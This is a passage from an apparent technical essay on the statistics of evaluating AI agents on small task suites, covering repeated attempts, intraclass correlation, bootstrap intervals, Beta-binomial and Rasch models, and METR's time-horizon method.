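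The only other way to get scores of 9 and 6 is for the rival to have solved the one task that the first agent failed. The disagreements would then be four to one, and the test would give p = 0.375. To get below the conventional 0.05, the first agent would need at least six disagreements, all in its favor, as could happen with scores of 9 and 3.

Miller recommends the same pairing but applies the normal approximation to the differences. On large suites, pairing helps because it reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores. In one of Miller's examples, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third. On ten tasks, the normal approximation is misleading. The differences are three ones and seven zeros, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.153, so the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 59.9 percentage points. This barely excludes zero,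 making the lead significant under the approximation (p = 0.0495), while the exact test gives p = 0.25.

Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the normal and bootstrap methods had poor coverage in small paired comparisons. They simulated two models whose results tended to agree on each question, and they recommend a Bayesian calculation that estimates this tendency along with the two success rates. They also accept the easier approach of treating the models separately. With a uniform prior for each success rate, the posteriors here are Beta(10, 2) and Beta(7, 5), and the probability that the first agent has the higher rate is about 93%.

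The 93% figure doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.25, which is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the agents are equal, not the chance that they are equal. The 93% depends on a prior in which the two rates are unrelated and could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When two versions of an agent differ only by a small change to the prompt, a large gap is unlikely to begin with, and a prior that reflected this would give a figure closer to 50%.

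## Why repeated attempts are not extra tasks

Suppose the company now makes ten attempts at each of its ten tasks, and the agent is Agent A, which always solves the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth. It succeeds in 90 of the 100 attempts. After the first attempt at each task, the other 90 attempts only repeat known results and give no information about how the agent would do on an eleventh task. The interval for the task-population rate should therefore still be 59.6% to 98.2%, which Wilson's formula gave for 9 of 10. Applying the formula to 90 of 100 gives 82.6% to 94.5%, which is too narrow because it treats repeated attempts as extra tasks.

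The narrower interval comes from treating 100 attempts as 100 tasks, each drawn separately from the population. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. It does no harm if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, but the more that chance varies between tasks, the more the interval understates the uncertainty.

### Two sources of variance

Let μ be the task-population rate, and suppose the M tasks are independent random draws from the population. The share of attempts that succeed on task i, c_i/N, can differ from μ because the task is easier or harder than average, and because the N attempts were lucky or unlucky:

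c_i/N − μ = (p_i − μ) + (c_i/N − p_i).

The variance of the difficulty part, p_i − μ, is the variance of success probabilities across the population, written τ². The luck part has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/N, by the binomial formula. Averaged over the population this is w/N, where w is the average of p(1 − p). Luck averages out to zero on every task, easy or hard, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. The score is the mean of M independent shares, so its variance is

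τ²/M + w/(MN).

More attempts reduce only the within-task term, w/(MN). More tasks reduce both terms.

One attempt at a randomly drawn task has variance μ(1 − μ), which equals τ² + w. Pooling all the attempts divides this whole sum by MN, even though repeating a task does not reduce τ², the variance between tasks. In Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. A second attempt per task then cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. For ten such tasks, the standard errors are as follows.

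| Attempts per task | Correct standard error | Standard error from pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
| 2 | 12.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 4 | 11.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 9.2 points | 1.6 points |

Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 20 attempts at each task. The mean success rate was 48.25%. Its standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the attempts by task and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as independent, which narrows the 95% interval from about 34–63% to 43–53%. An interval that is 2.9 times too narrow contains the true value only about half the time.

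The within-task term alone gives the correct standard error for the fixed-suite rate on these 20 tasks, 0.020. Pooling gives 0.025, which is slightly too large for that rate and far too small for the population rate.

The correct standard error for the population is the standard deviation of the M tasks' success rates, divided by √M. The success rates already vary for both reasons, so this standard error covers both terms. Miller gets almost the same result from clustered standard errors, a social science method for observations that come in groups. The method also applies to groups of related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

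### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

r = τ²/(τ² + w).

It is also the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly drawn task. If the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the others, r is 1. If every task has the same success probability, r is 0. Written in terms of r, the variance of the score becomes

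μ(1 − μ)/(MN) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

This is the pooled variance multiplied by a penalty for repetition. Dividing the number of attempts by the same penalty gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the population:

MN/(1 + (N − 1)r).

With r = 0.6, ten attempts at each of ten tasks give an effective sample size of 100/6.4, or about 16 independent observations. Two attempts at each task give 12.5, and five give 14.7. More attempts can't raise it above M/r, which is 16.7 here.

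The company's 90 successes might consist of seven tasks solved ten times out of ten, two solved nine times and one solved twice. The variance of the ten shares is 0.062, so the standard error is 7.9 points, compared with 3.0 from pooling. The average within-task variance, w, is 0.038. The variance of the shares includes w/10, so we subtract that to get a τ² of 0.058, which gives an r of 0.61. Wilson's formula, with a 90% success rate and the effective sample size, gives an interval of about 67% to 98%. The ninety extra attempts raised the lower end by only seven points. They improved the estimate of the fixed-suite rate much more, reducing its standard error to 1.9 points.

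Ten tasks also give only a rough estimate of r. The standard formula, which assumes normally distributed data, gives a standard error of about 0.13, so the effective sample size could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 24.

### Correlations in real evaluations

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured r on two sets of questions for agents. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. The answers are short, but finding them may require web searches, files and calculations. FRAMES has 824 questions that require agents to combine facts from several documents, and the researchers used 50 of them. They ran 64 attempts at each question. Both models in the GAIA results below could search the web.

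| GAIA questions | GPT-4o: success rate | GPT-4o: r | GPT-5: success rate | GPT-5: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| Level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On FRAMES, r ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight model configurations, four of which used web search. Most of these values lie between 0.5 and 0.77. In that range, ten tasks give at most as much information as 13 to 20 independent observations, no matter how many times the agent repeats them.

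Pooling is an easy mistake to make. Even Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula in their advice on confidence intervals. For GPT-4o on Level 1, that formula would give 22.7% plus or minus 1.4 points, but their results table gives plus or minus 8.7 points, which matches the spread between questions.

They report that estimates of r settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on Levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on Level 3. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Much of this decline comes from their estimator, which uses the variance of the observed shares as τ² without subtracting w/N. For GPT-5 on Level 1, we would expect an estimate of about 0.80 with two attempts from that omission alone, and they found 0.797. An evaluator who subtracts w/N should need far fewer than 32 attempts, and the number of tasks then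 becomes the main limit on precision.

The intraclass correlation r is the right number for an effective sample size, but it doesn't measure how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Mustahsan and colleagues also use it to measure consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3 because its r is twice as high. Their own variances show that GPT-5 is less consistent. Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average rate of disagreement is 2w, which on Level 3 is about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o gave steadier results because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's r is higher because it can solve some of the questions and not others, which increases the variance between tasks.

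Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency more directly. They score each task as (2c_i/N − 1)², where c_i is the number of successes in N attempts, and average the scores. A task scores 1 if all its attempts end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. They ran 15 models five times on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks that had passed a check for errors. Consistency was low for every model and improved little over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Smaller models may also score well because they fail some tasks every time, since a task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

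### How far a score moves between runs

When an evaluator reruns the same suite, the score can change only through within-task variance. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this change on SWE-bench Verified with 60,000 runs. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks. Depending on the combination, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points (median 1.5).

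Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), didn't remove the variation. Devstral-2, run in the simple nano-agent harness, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% at a temperature of 0.2 and between 60.6% and 66.6% at zero. Servers process requests in changing batches and do the arithmetic in a varying order, so rounding errors differ and can change which token is most probable.

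A single different token can determine whether a run succeeds. In two runs of the same repair at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

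Temperature zero can also change the average. In nano-agent, it lowered the success rate of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who used that setting to get steadier scores would have measured a much weaker agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement on the fixed suite takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. In the other harness, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a mean of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were a random sample, one run would estimate the population rate with a standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 for the fixed suite, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 for the population. On ten tasks with the same mix of difficulty, the standard deviation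 between runs would be about 11 points, or slightly more than one task.

### Two published intervals

Two benchmarks from 2026 are similar in size and both repeat every task, but they publish different kinds of interval.

Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, tested coding agents on 101 bugs in Microsoft's accounting and business software. They ran the whole suite five times and bootstrapped the five success rates. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65.1% of the bugs, with an interval of 62.6% to 67.6%. They explain that the interval reflects variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so it is an interval for the fixed-suite rate.

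In *EpiBench*, Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 106 analyses of epigenomic data, which record how cells regulate their genes. Because repeated attempts at a task aren't independent samples, they calculated each task's share of successes and built a Student t interval from the 106 shares. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in a harness called Pi, passed 143 of 318 attempts, or 45.0%, with an interval of 36.3% to 53.7%. This method is suited to estimating the task-population rate.

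The choice of method affects the width of the interval more than the difference between the benchmarks does. For EpiBench, the fixed-suite calculation gives an interval of about 42% to 48%, and pooling gives 39.5% to 50.4%. The BC-Bench agent fixed 51 bugs on every attempt, and all 176 of its failures fell on the other 50. Those counts imply an interval of plus or minus seven to nine points if it is based on the spread between tasks, rather than 2.5. A reader who compared the two published intervals might wrongly conclude that BC-Bench is a much more precise test.

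Each interval is also probably too narrow, even for its own purpose. Five numbers are very few to bootstrap, and a t interval for the same five would typically be more than 50% wider. The EpiBench interval assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a population, but they come from a handful of datasets, and Muralidharan and colleagues note that some mistakes recur across related tasks. The true uncertainty about other epigenomic work is therefore probably larger.

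### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With a budget of R runs, MN = R and the variance for the population rate is τ²/M + w/R. The within-task term, w/R, is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible, with one attempt each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which τ² is five times w. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four attempts each than with ten tasks and 40 attempts each. Trying 400 tasks once each would reduce the 100-task standard error by almost half.

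That calculation treats new tasks as free, and for long agentic tasks they are not. If preparing a task costs a and one attempt costs b, the variance for a given total cost is lowest when

N = √((a/b) × (1 − r)/r).

With r = 0.6 and a task that costs as much to prepare as 24 attempts, the best number of attempts per task is four. A budget equal to 280 attempts would pay for ten tasks tried four times each, equivalent to 14 independent observations. It could instead pay for eleven tasks tried once, equivalent to 11, or eight tasks tried ten times each, equivalent to 12.5. A few repeats per task therefore make sense when tasks are expensive, but dozens of repeats on a small suite rarely do. If the tasks already exist, a is close to zero and the evaluator should use all of them before repeating any.

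For the fixed-suite rate, the evaluator already has all the relevant tasks, so every run after the first pass should be a repeat. Repeating every task equally is simple but not the most efficient choice. If task i gets n_i attempts, the variance of the estimated rate is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i, divided by M². It is lowest when n_i is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), which is called Neyman allocation. Tasks that succeed about half the time get the most attempts, and tasks that always succeed or always fail need no repeats. If the shares in the company's results (seven tasks at 100%, two at 90% and one at 20%) were the true probabilities, this rule would cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.0 for the same 100 runs.

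The true probabilities are unknown, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a pilot stage with the same number of attempts at every task, followed by a second stage that concentrates on the uncertain ones. The evaluator must fix the weights of the two stages in advance. Simply averaging all the attempts at each task can introduce bias, because the pilot results decide where the later attempts go. A small pilot can also mislead, since an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed on three attempts in a row 73% of the time.

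Repeating some tasks is useful even when one run per task would give the exact answer, because the evaluator can't know this from single runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average of all 4,400 results. If the five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives that average exactly. But an evaluator who has seen only one run per task must allow for the possibility that the other runs differ, so the interval has to be wide. Cheng and colleagues run every task once and 220 tasks, chosen at random beforehand, a second time, for 1,100 runs in total. When few of the pairs disagree, they can justify a narrower interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their interval was narrower on average than the interval from 1,100 results picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

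An evaluator might also drop some tasks in order to repeat the rest more often. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tests how many of a benchmark's tasks are needed to reproduce the comparisons between agents that the full set supports. When any difference in score counted, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld and 25% for τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left 27% of the comparisons unresolved. When only differences above ten points counted, 35% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks were enough. The share of tasks an evaluator can safely drop may therefore differ greatly between suites.

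### The cluster bootstrap with ten tasks

The cluster bootstrap is a common way to get an interval that accounts for how attempts are grouped by task. It works like the ordinary bootstrap but resamples whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together. Resampling the 100 attempts individually would repeat the pooling mistake.

The main advantage of bootstrapping is that it works for almost any statistic, including pass@k, without a new formula for each. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple mean on a large suite and reserves it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes.

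With ten tasks, the result depends heavily on one or two of them. For the company's results, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 74% to 100%. Nearly all of that width comes from the one task that the agent solved only twice in ten attempts, which is missing from 35% of the resamples. Without that task in the suite, the interval would have been a few points wide. The bootstrap resamples only the tasks in the suite, so it can't account for kinds of difficulty that the suite left out.

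Even without such an outlier, the interval is too narrow. For ten normally distributed shares, it is about 18% narrower than the t interval and contains the true mean roughly 90% of the time instead of 95%. Coverage is much worse when success rates are near 100%. Suppose an agent always solves 90% of the tasks in a population and never solves the rest. A random suite of ten contains only solvable tasks 35% of the time. All the attempts then succeed, every resample has a mean of 100%, and the interval has zero width and misses the true rate of 90%. Its coverage is therefore only 65%, the same as for the normal approximation with single attempts, and more repeats don't improve it.

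The t interval works no better for a suite of perfect scores, and for the company's results it runs from 72% to 108%. Wilson's formula with an effective sample size stays within 0% and 100%, but it needs a value for r, which can't be estimated from the data when every attempt succeeds. The cautious choice is then r = 1, which counts each task once. Ten tasks solved ten times each then give the same interval as ten tasks solved once each, 72.2% to 100%.

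## Models in which tasks differ in difficulty

Suppose the "9 of 10" in the announcement came from five attempts at each task, and the company counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The agent succeeded five times on two tasks, four times on three, three times on one, twice on two, once on one, and never on the last. That makes 30 successes in 50 attempts, a single-attempt success rate of 60%.

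The effective sample size gives an interval for that rate, but some questions require a model of how tasks differ in difficulty. A user may want to know how likely the agent is to succeed on a sixth attempt at a task it passed five times out of five. A buyer may want to predict the agent's success rate on their own tasks, which are harder than these ten, or compare the agent with a rival that attempted different tasks.

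### The Beta-binomial model

In the Beta-binomial model, each task's success probability p_i is an independent draw from one Beta distribution, and the attempts at that task then succeed or fail independently with probability p_i. The evaluator estimates the distribution's two parameters from all the tasks together. The average success rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. If the sum is large, all tasks have nearly the same success probability, and if it is well below 1, most tasks have success probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The intraclass correlation r, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, is 1/(1 + sum).

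The company's results are most probable when the parameters are about 1.5 and 1, which gives an average of 60% and an r of 0.29. This Beta(1.5, 1) distribution can serve as the prior for each task. A task with c successes in five attempts has the posterior Beta(1.5 + c, 6 − c), whose mean is (c + 1.5)/7.5.

| Successes in 5 attempts | Number of tasks | Observed share | Estimated success probability |
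|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 87% |
| 4 | 3 | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 20% |

Each estimate is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the task's own success rate and one third on the overall average, a method called partial pooling. Without pooling, tasks with perfect scores would keep their 100%, and with complete pooling every task would get 60%. Partial pooling gives the tasks with perfect scores 87% because some of those scores are luck. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task still passes five attempts in a row a third of the time. The pull towards the average weakens with more attempts, and 50 successes in 50 attempts would give 98%.

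A company that let the agent work unsupervised on the two tasks it never failed should therefore expect a failure rate of about one in eight, and possibly much higher, since the 95% credible interval for each task's success rate runs from 57% to 99.6%. The average over the ten tasks stays at 60%, because partial pooling changes the estimates for single tasks but not the overall rate when every task has the same number of attempts.

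A single Beta distribution can't represent every pattern, for example a suite with three clusters of difficulty. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, with the number chosen by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. With five attempts at each of 3,600 graduate-level science questions, they found that a single Beta was the best choice by this criterion every time. They use the fitted curve mainly to forecast success over many more attempts than anyone has made.

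### Ability and difficulty

The Beta-binomial model treats tasks as interchangeable before the results come in, and it makes no use of how other agents did on the same tasks. Item response models, which come from educational testing, do use this information. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(success on task i) = logistic(θ − b_i), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

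Here θ is the agent's ability and b_i is the task's difficulty. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of success, 2 to 88% and −2 to 12%. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. An agent with an ability of 1 would succeed on 88% of attempts at a task of difficulty −1 and 12% of attempts at a task of difficulty 3.

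In the Rasch model, success rises with ability equally steeply on every task. The two-parameter model gives each task its own steepness, called discrimination:

P(success on task i) = logistic(a_i(θ − b_i)).

If a_i is 2, an agent two units above the task's difficulty succeeds 98% of the time, and an agent two units below it succeeds 2% of the time. If a_i is 0.5, these chances are 73% and 27%. A low value can mean that the outcome depends largely on luck, as when a verifier sometimes rejects correct work. A negative value means that weaker agents do better, which usually indicates a fault in the task.

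These parameters determine how much information an attempt provides about ability, measured by the Fisher information, a_i²p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten Rasch tasks on which the agent has a 50% chance of success give a standard error of 0.63. Ten on which it has a 90% chance give 1.05, and it would take 28 of these to match the ten harder tasks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses this formula to test a new agent adaptively. At each step, the evaluator runs the task with the highest expected information, then updates the ability estimate.

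The Rasch model is also a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression common in biology and the social sciences. For a yes-or-no outcome, the regression predicts the log-odds as a sum of effects. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed unknowns, such as the agents' abilities, while others are random draws from a normal distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates. Each task's random effect is its difficulty with the sign reversed, and partial pooling applies to it as in the Beta-binomial model. The two-parameter model is not a generalized linear mixed model because it multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability.

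Evaluators must also decide how to include repeated attempts in the model. The main analysis in *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which models coding agents, records only the majority outcome of an agent's attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, so three successes in five count the same as five in five. An alternative analysis in the same paper preserves the information about consistency by including every attempt. It assumes that an agent's attempts at the same task are independent and have the same probability of success.

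*CWE-bench* (2026), a software-security suite, also uses every attempt, fitting a Rasch model to 250 tasks that each agent attempted four times. The fitted abilities put the agents in the same order as pass@1, because in a Rasch model with equal numbers of attempts the ability estimate depends only on the total number of successes. An evaluator who only wants a ranking therefore gains nothing from the model in that case, but the model also puts agents and tasks on a common scale. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%, and 66 tasks had difficulties above the strongest agent's ability. Refitting the model to resampled data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 for that count.

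### What one agent's results can't separate

The Rasch model uses only the difference θ − b_i, so adding 1 to the agent's ability and to every task's difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. Statisticians say that ability and difficulty are not identified. The company's 60% is therefore equally consistent with a weak agent on easy tasks and a strong agent on hard ones. More attempts can't distinguish the two, because they only make the estimates of the differences more precise.

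Software gets around this with a convention, such as setting the average difficulty in the suite to zero. The ability it reports is then relative to these ten tasks, so it is the success rate on another scale. For the estimate to have meaning beyond these tasks, the evaluator needs results from other agents on the same tasks or has to include tasks of known difficulty. Discrimination is even harder to estimate, because a single agent has only one success probability per task, and more attempts cannot separate the task's difficulty from its discrimination.

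The problem matters most when two vendors each test their own agent on their own tasks. If the company's agent passes nine of its ten tasks and a rival's agent passes six of ten different ones, the two results have no agent or task in common. A Bayesian model will still estimate an ability for each agent, because a prior that centres both sets of difficulties on zero assumes that the two suites are equally hard on average. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) warns in its analysis of agent leaderboards that priors can yield estimates for such disconnected groups, but that the data do not support those estimates.

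According to *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a task's fitted difficulty can reflect its feasibility, the strictness of its grading, its familiarity to the agents, and noise, as well as how demanding the work is. A task that is impossible because its instructions omit a password would appear extremely difficult. An agent's fitted ability can likewise reflect the quality of its harness.

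### Tasks that the agent always or never solves

If an agent passes a task on all five attempts, the task's difficulty b_i has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as b_i goes to minus infinity. If the agent fails every attempt, the likelihood keeps rising as b_i goes to plus infinity. With several agents, this happens only for tasks that every agent always passes or every agent always fails.

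A prior on difficulty gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the agent's ability is 0 and difficulties have a normal prior centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty for the task it passed five times is −1.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 76%. With a standard deviation of 2 it is −2.1, or 89%, and with 3 it is −2.7, or 94%.

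Such tasks are common in agent suites. In *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), four models evaluated on GAIA passed or failed all their attempts on most tasks. *CWE-bench* uses hollow circles to mark the tasks that every agent always or never solved, so readers can see which difficulty estimates rest on little evidence.

### The typical task and the average task

Converting the average log-odds from a mixed model into a percentage gives the success rate on a task of average difficulty, which can differ from the average success rate over all tasks. Suppose the log-odds of success vary between tasks with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. An agent succeeds on a task of average difficulty with probability logistic(3), or 95%, but its average success rate over all the tasks is about 87%.

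The two differ because the logistic curve flattens near 100%, so hard tasks lower the average much more than easy ones raise it. On a task one standard deviation easier than average, the log-odds are 5 and the success rate is 99%, four points higher than on a task of average difficulty. On a task one standard deviation harder, the log-odds are 1 and the success rate is 73%, which is 22 points lower.

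The evaluator has to average the success probabilities over the whole distribution of difficulty to get the task-population rate from such a model. A buyer who plans to use the agent on many different tasks needs the 87% figure, because the 95% figure would lead them to expect fewer than half the failures that will occur.

### Evidence from larger evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a paper and software package for fitting these models to AI evaluations. In its agentic example, Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with ten attempts per task and model. For o1 and o3-mini, they also varied how much reasoning the model did before answering. The data contained 11,650 attempts.

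Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models using a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. A Beta-binomial model predicted better than an otherwise identical binomial one, which is good evidence that a plain binomial model doesn't fit agent data with many always-solved and never-solved tasks. The Beta-binomial model also predicted better than a simpler "null" model that ignores reasoning effort, and they take this as evidence that effort matters. That inference is weaker because the null model is also plain binomial, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort. The fitted effects are more direct evidence, with more effort helping o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty and o1 at all but the hardest.

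Luettgau and colleagues recommend their method for "low-data" evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but their low-data test has ten attempts at each of 165 tasks. Their results therefore support using the model with few attempts per task and provide little evidence about using it on a suite of ten tasks.

Another of their examples shows how a prior can conflict with the data when there are few groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Their model treats the two domains as draws from a common distribution. Its prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 log-odds, but the observed rates are 1.8 log-odds apart. Thousands of questions per domain easily outweigh this prior, but five tasks per domain would be too few, and the model would pull the two estimates together.

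They also propose concluding that two systems perform equivalently if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky on small suites. An agent with 9 successes in 10 tasks has an interval of 59% to 98%, and a rival tested on many more tasks might have one of 80% to 86%. The second interval lies inside the first only because 10 tasks give such a wide interval, and the agents' true success rates could still differ by 20 points.

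In the NIST report that distinguishes fixed-suite from task-population rates, Keller and colleagues also tested mixed models. They analysed 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). For the task-population rate, they compared a mixed model with two simpler methods. One was the plain average, and the other first averaged repeated answers to each question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three gave similar estimates, and the mixed model's intervals were the narrowest. In simulated data, where the true rate is known, they found that the mixed model estimated it correctly.

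That extra precision depends on added assumptions, as NIST acknowledges, and on having many models, many questions and repeated answers, conditions that small agent suites rarely meet. NIST's fitted difficulties also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models tested. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to these estimates, so an evaluator can't safely replace fitted difficulties with a human expert's guess.

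NIST also used the variance decomposition to compare two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about tables of penguins varied more between questions, and less between repeated attempts at the same question, than results on questions about logical fallacies. Despite their similar averages, the two tasks thus differed in the same way as Agent A and Agent B in the first section, though to a lesser degree.

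*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of single items, the cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models like those in *HiBayES*. It uses an agentic benchmark to test how much each method's estimates change with the amount of data. The Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap.

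Stability is useful, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. When data are scarce, a prior keeps estimates stable whether or not they are near the truth, and a method that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. For ten tasks, the result is a reason to distrust the cluster bootstrap, and the calculations in the previous section support the same conclusion. Before trusting the Bayesian estimate instead, one would want to know how it changes under other priors.

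### Human time in place of difficulty

METR's time-horizon method is a close relative of the item response model. Instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results, METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do each task. It then fits, for each agent,

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time, α plays the part of ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time, 2^(α/β). For example, an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

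The human times solve the identification problem because they fix the difficulties without reference to any agent. They also put the answer in units that people understand. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the data behind version 1.1 of the method, which cover 228 software tasks in 79 families. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate. When METR (2026) released that version in January, it corrected or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. New estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old intervals.

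METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents new evidence on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

The task suite badly needed longer tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the best models having nearly exhausted the suite. The interval is narrower for most models, typically a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

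That interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of curve. The same note reports that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, gives an example from the original 2025 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. The essay objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

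Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They refitted the data for 26 AI systems, using one flexible curve for all of them to convert human time into difficulty. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a system needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours. The shared curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each system, without success.

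METR's intervals also treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

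With ten tasks, the method can fail to produce a single estimate. If the company's agent had made one attempt at each task, solved nine that take people less than an hour, and failed one that takes four hours, an infinitely steep curve would fit the results perfectly. The 50% horizon could then lie anywhere between the longest solved task and the failed one. Ten tasks are also too few to measure a horizon at high reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. The figure of 300 matches the rule of three.

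### How much ten tasks can tell a model

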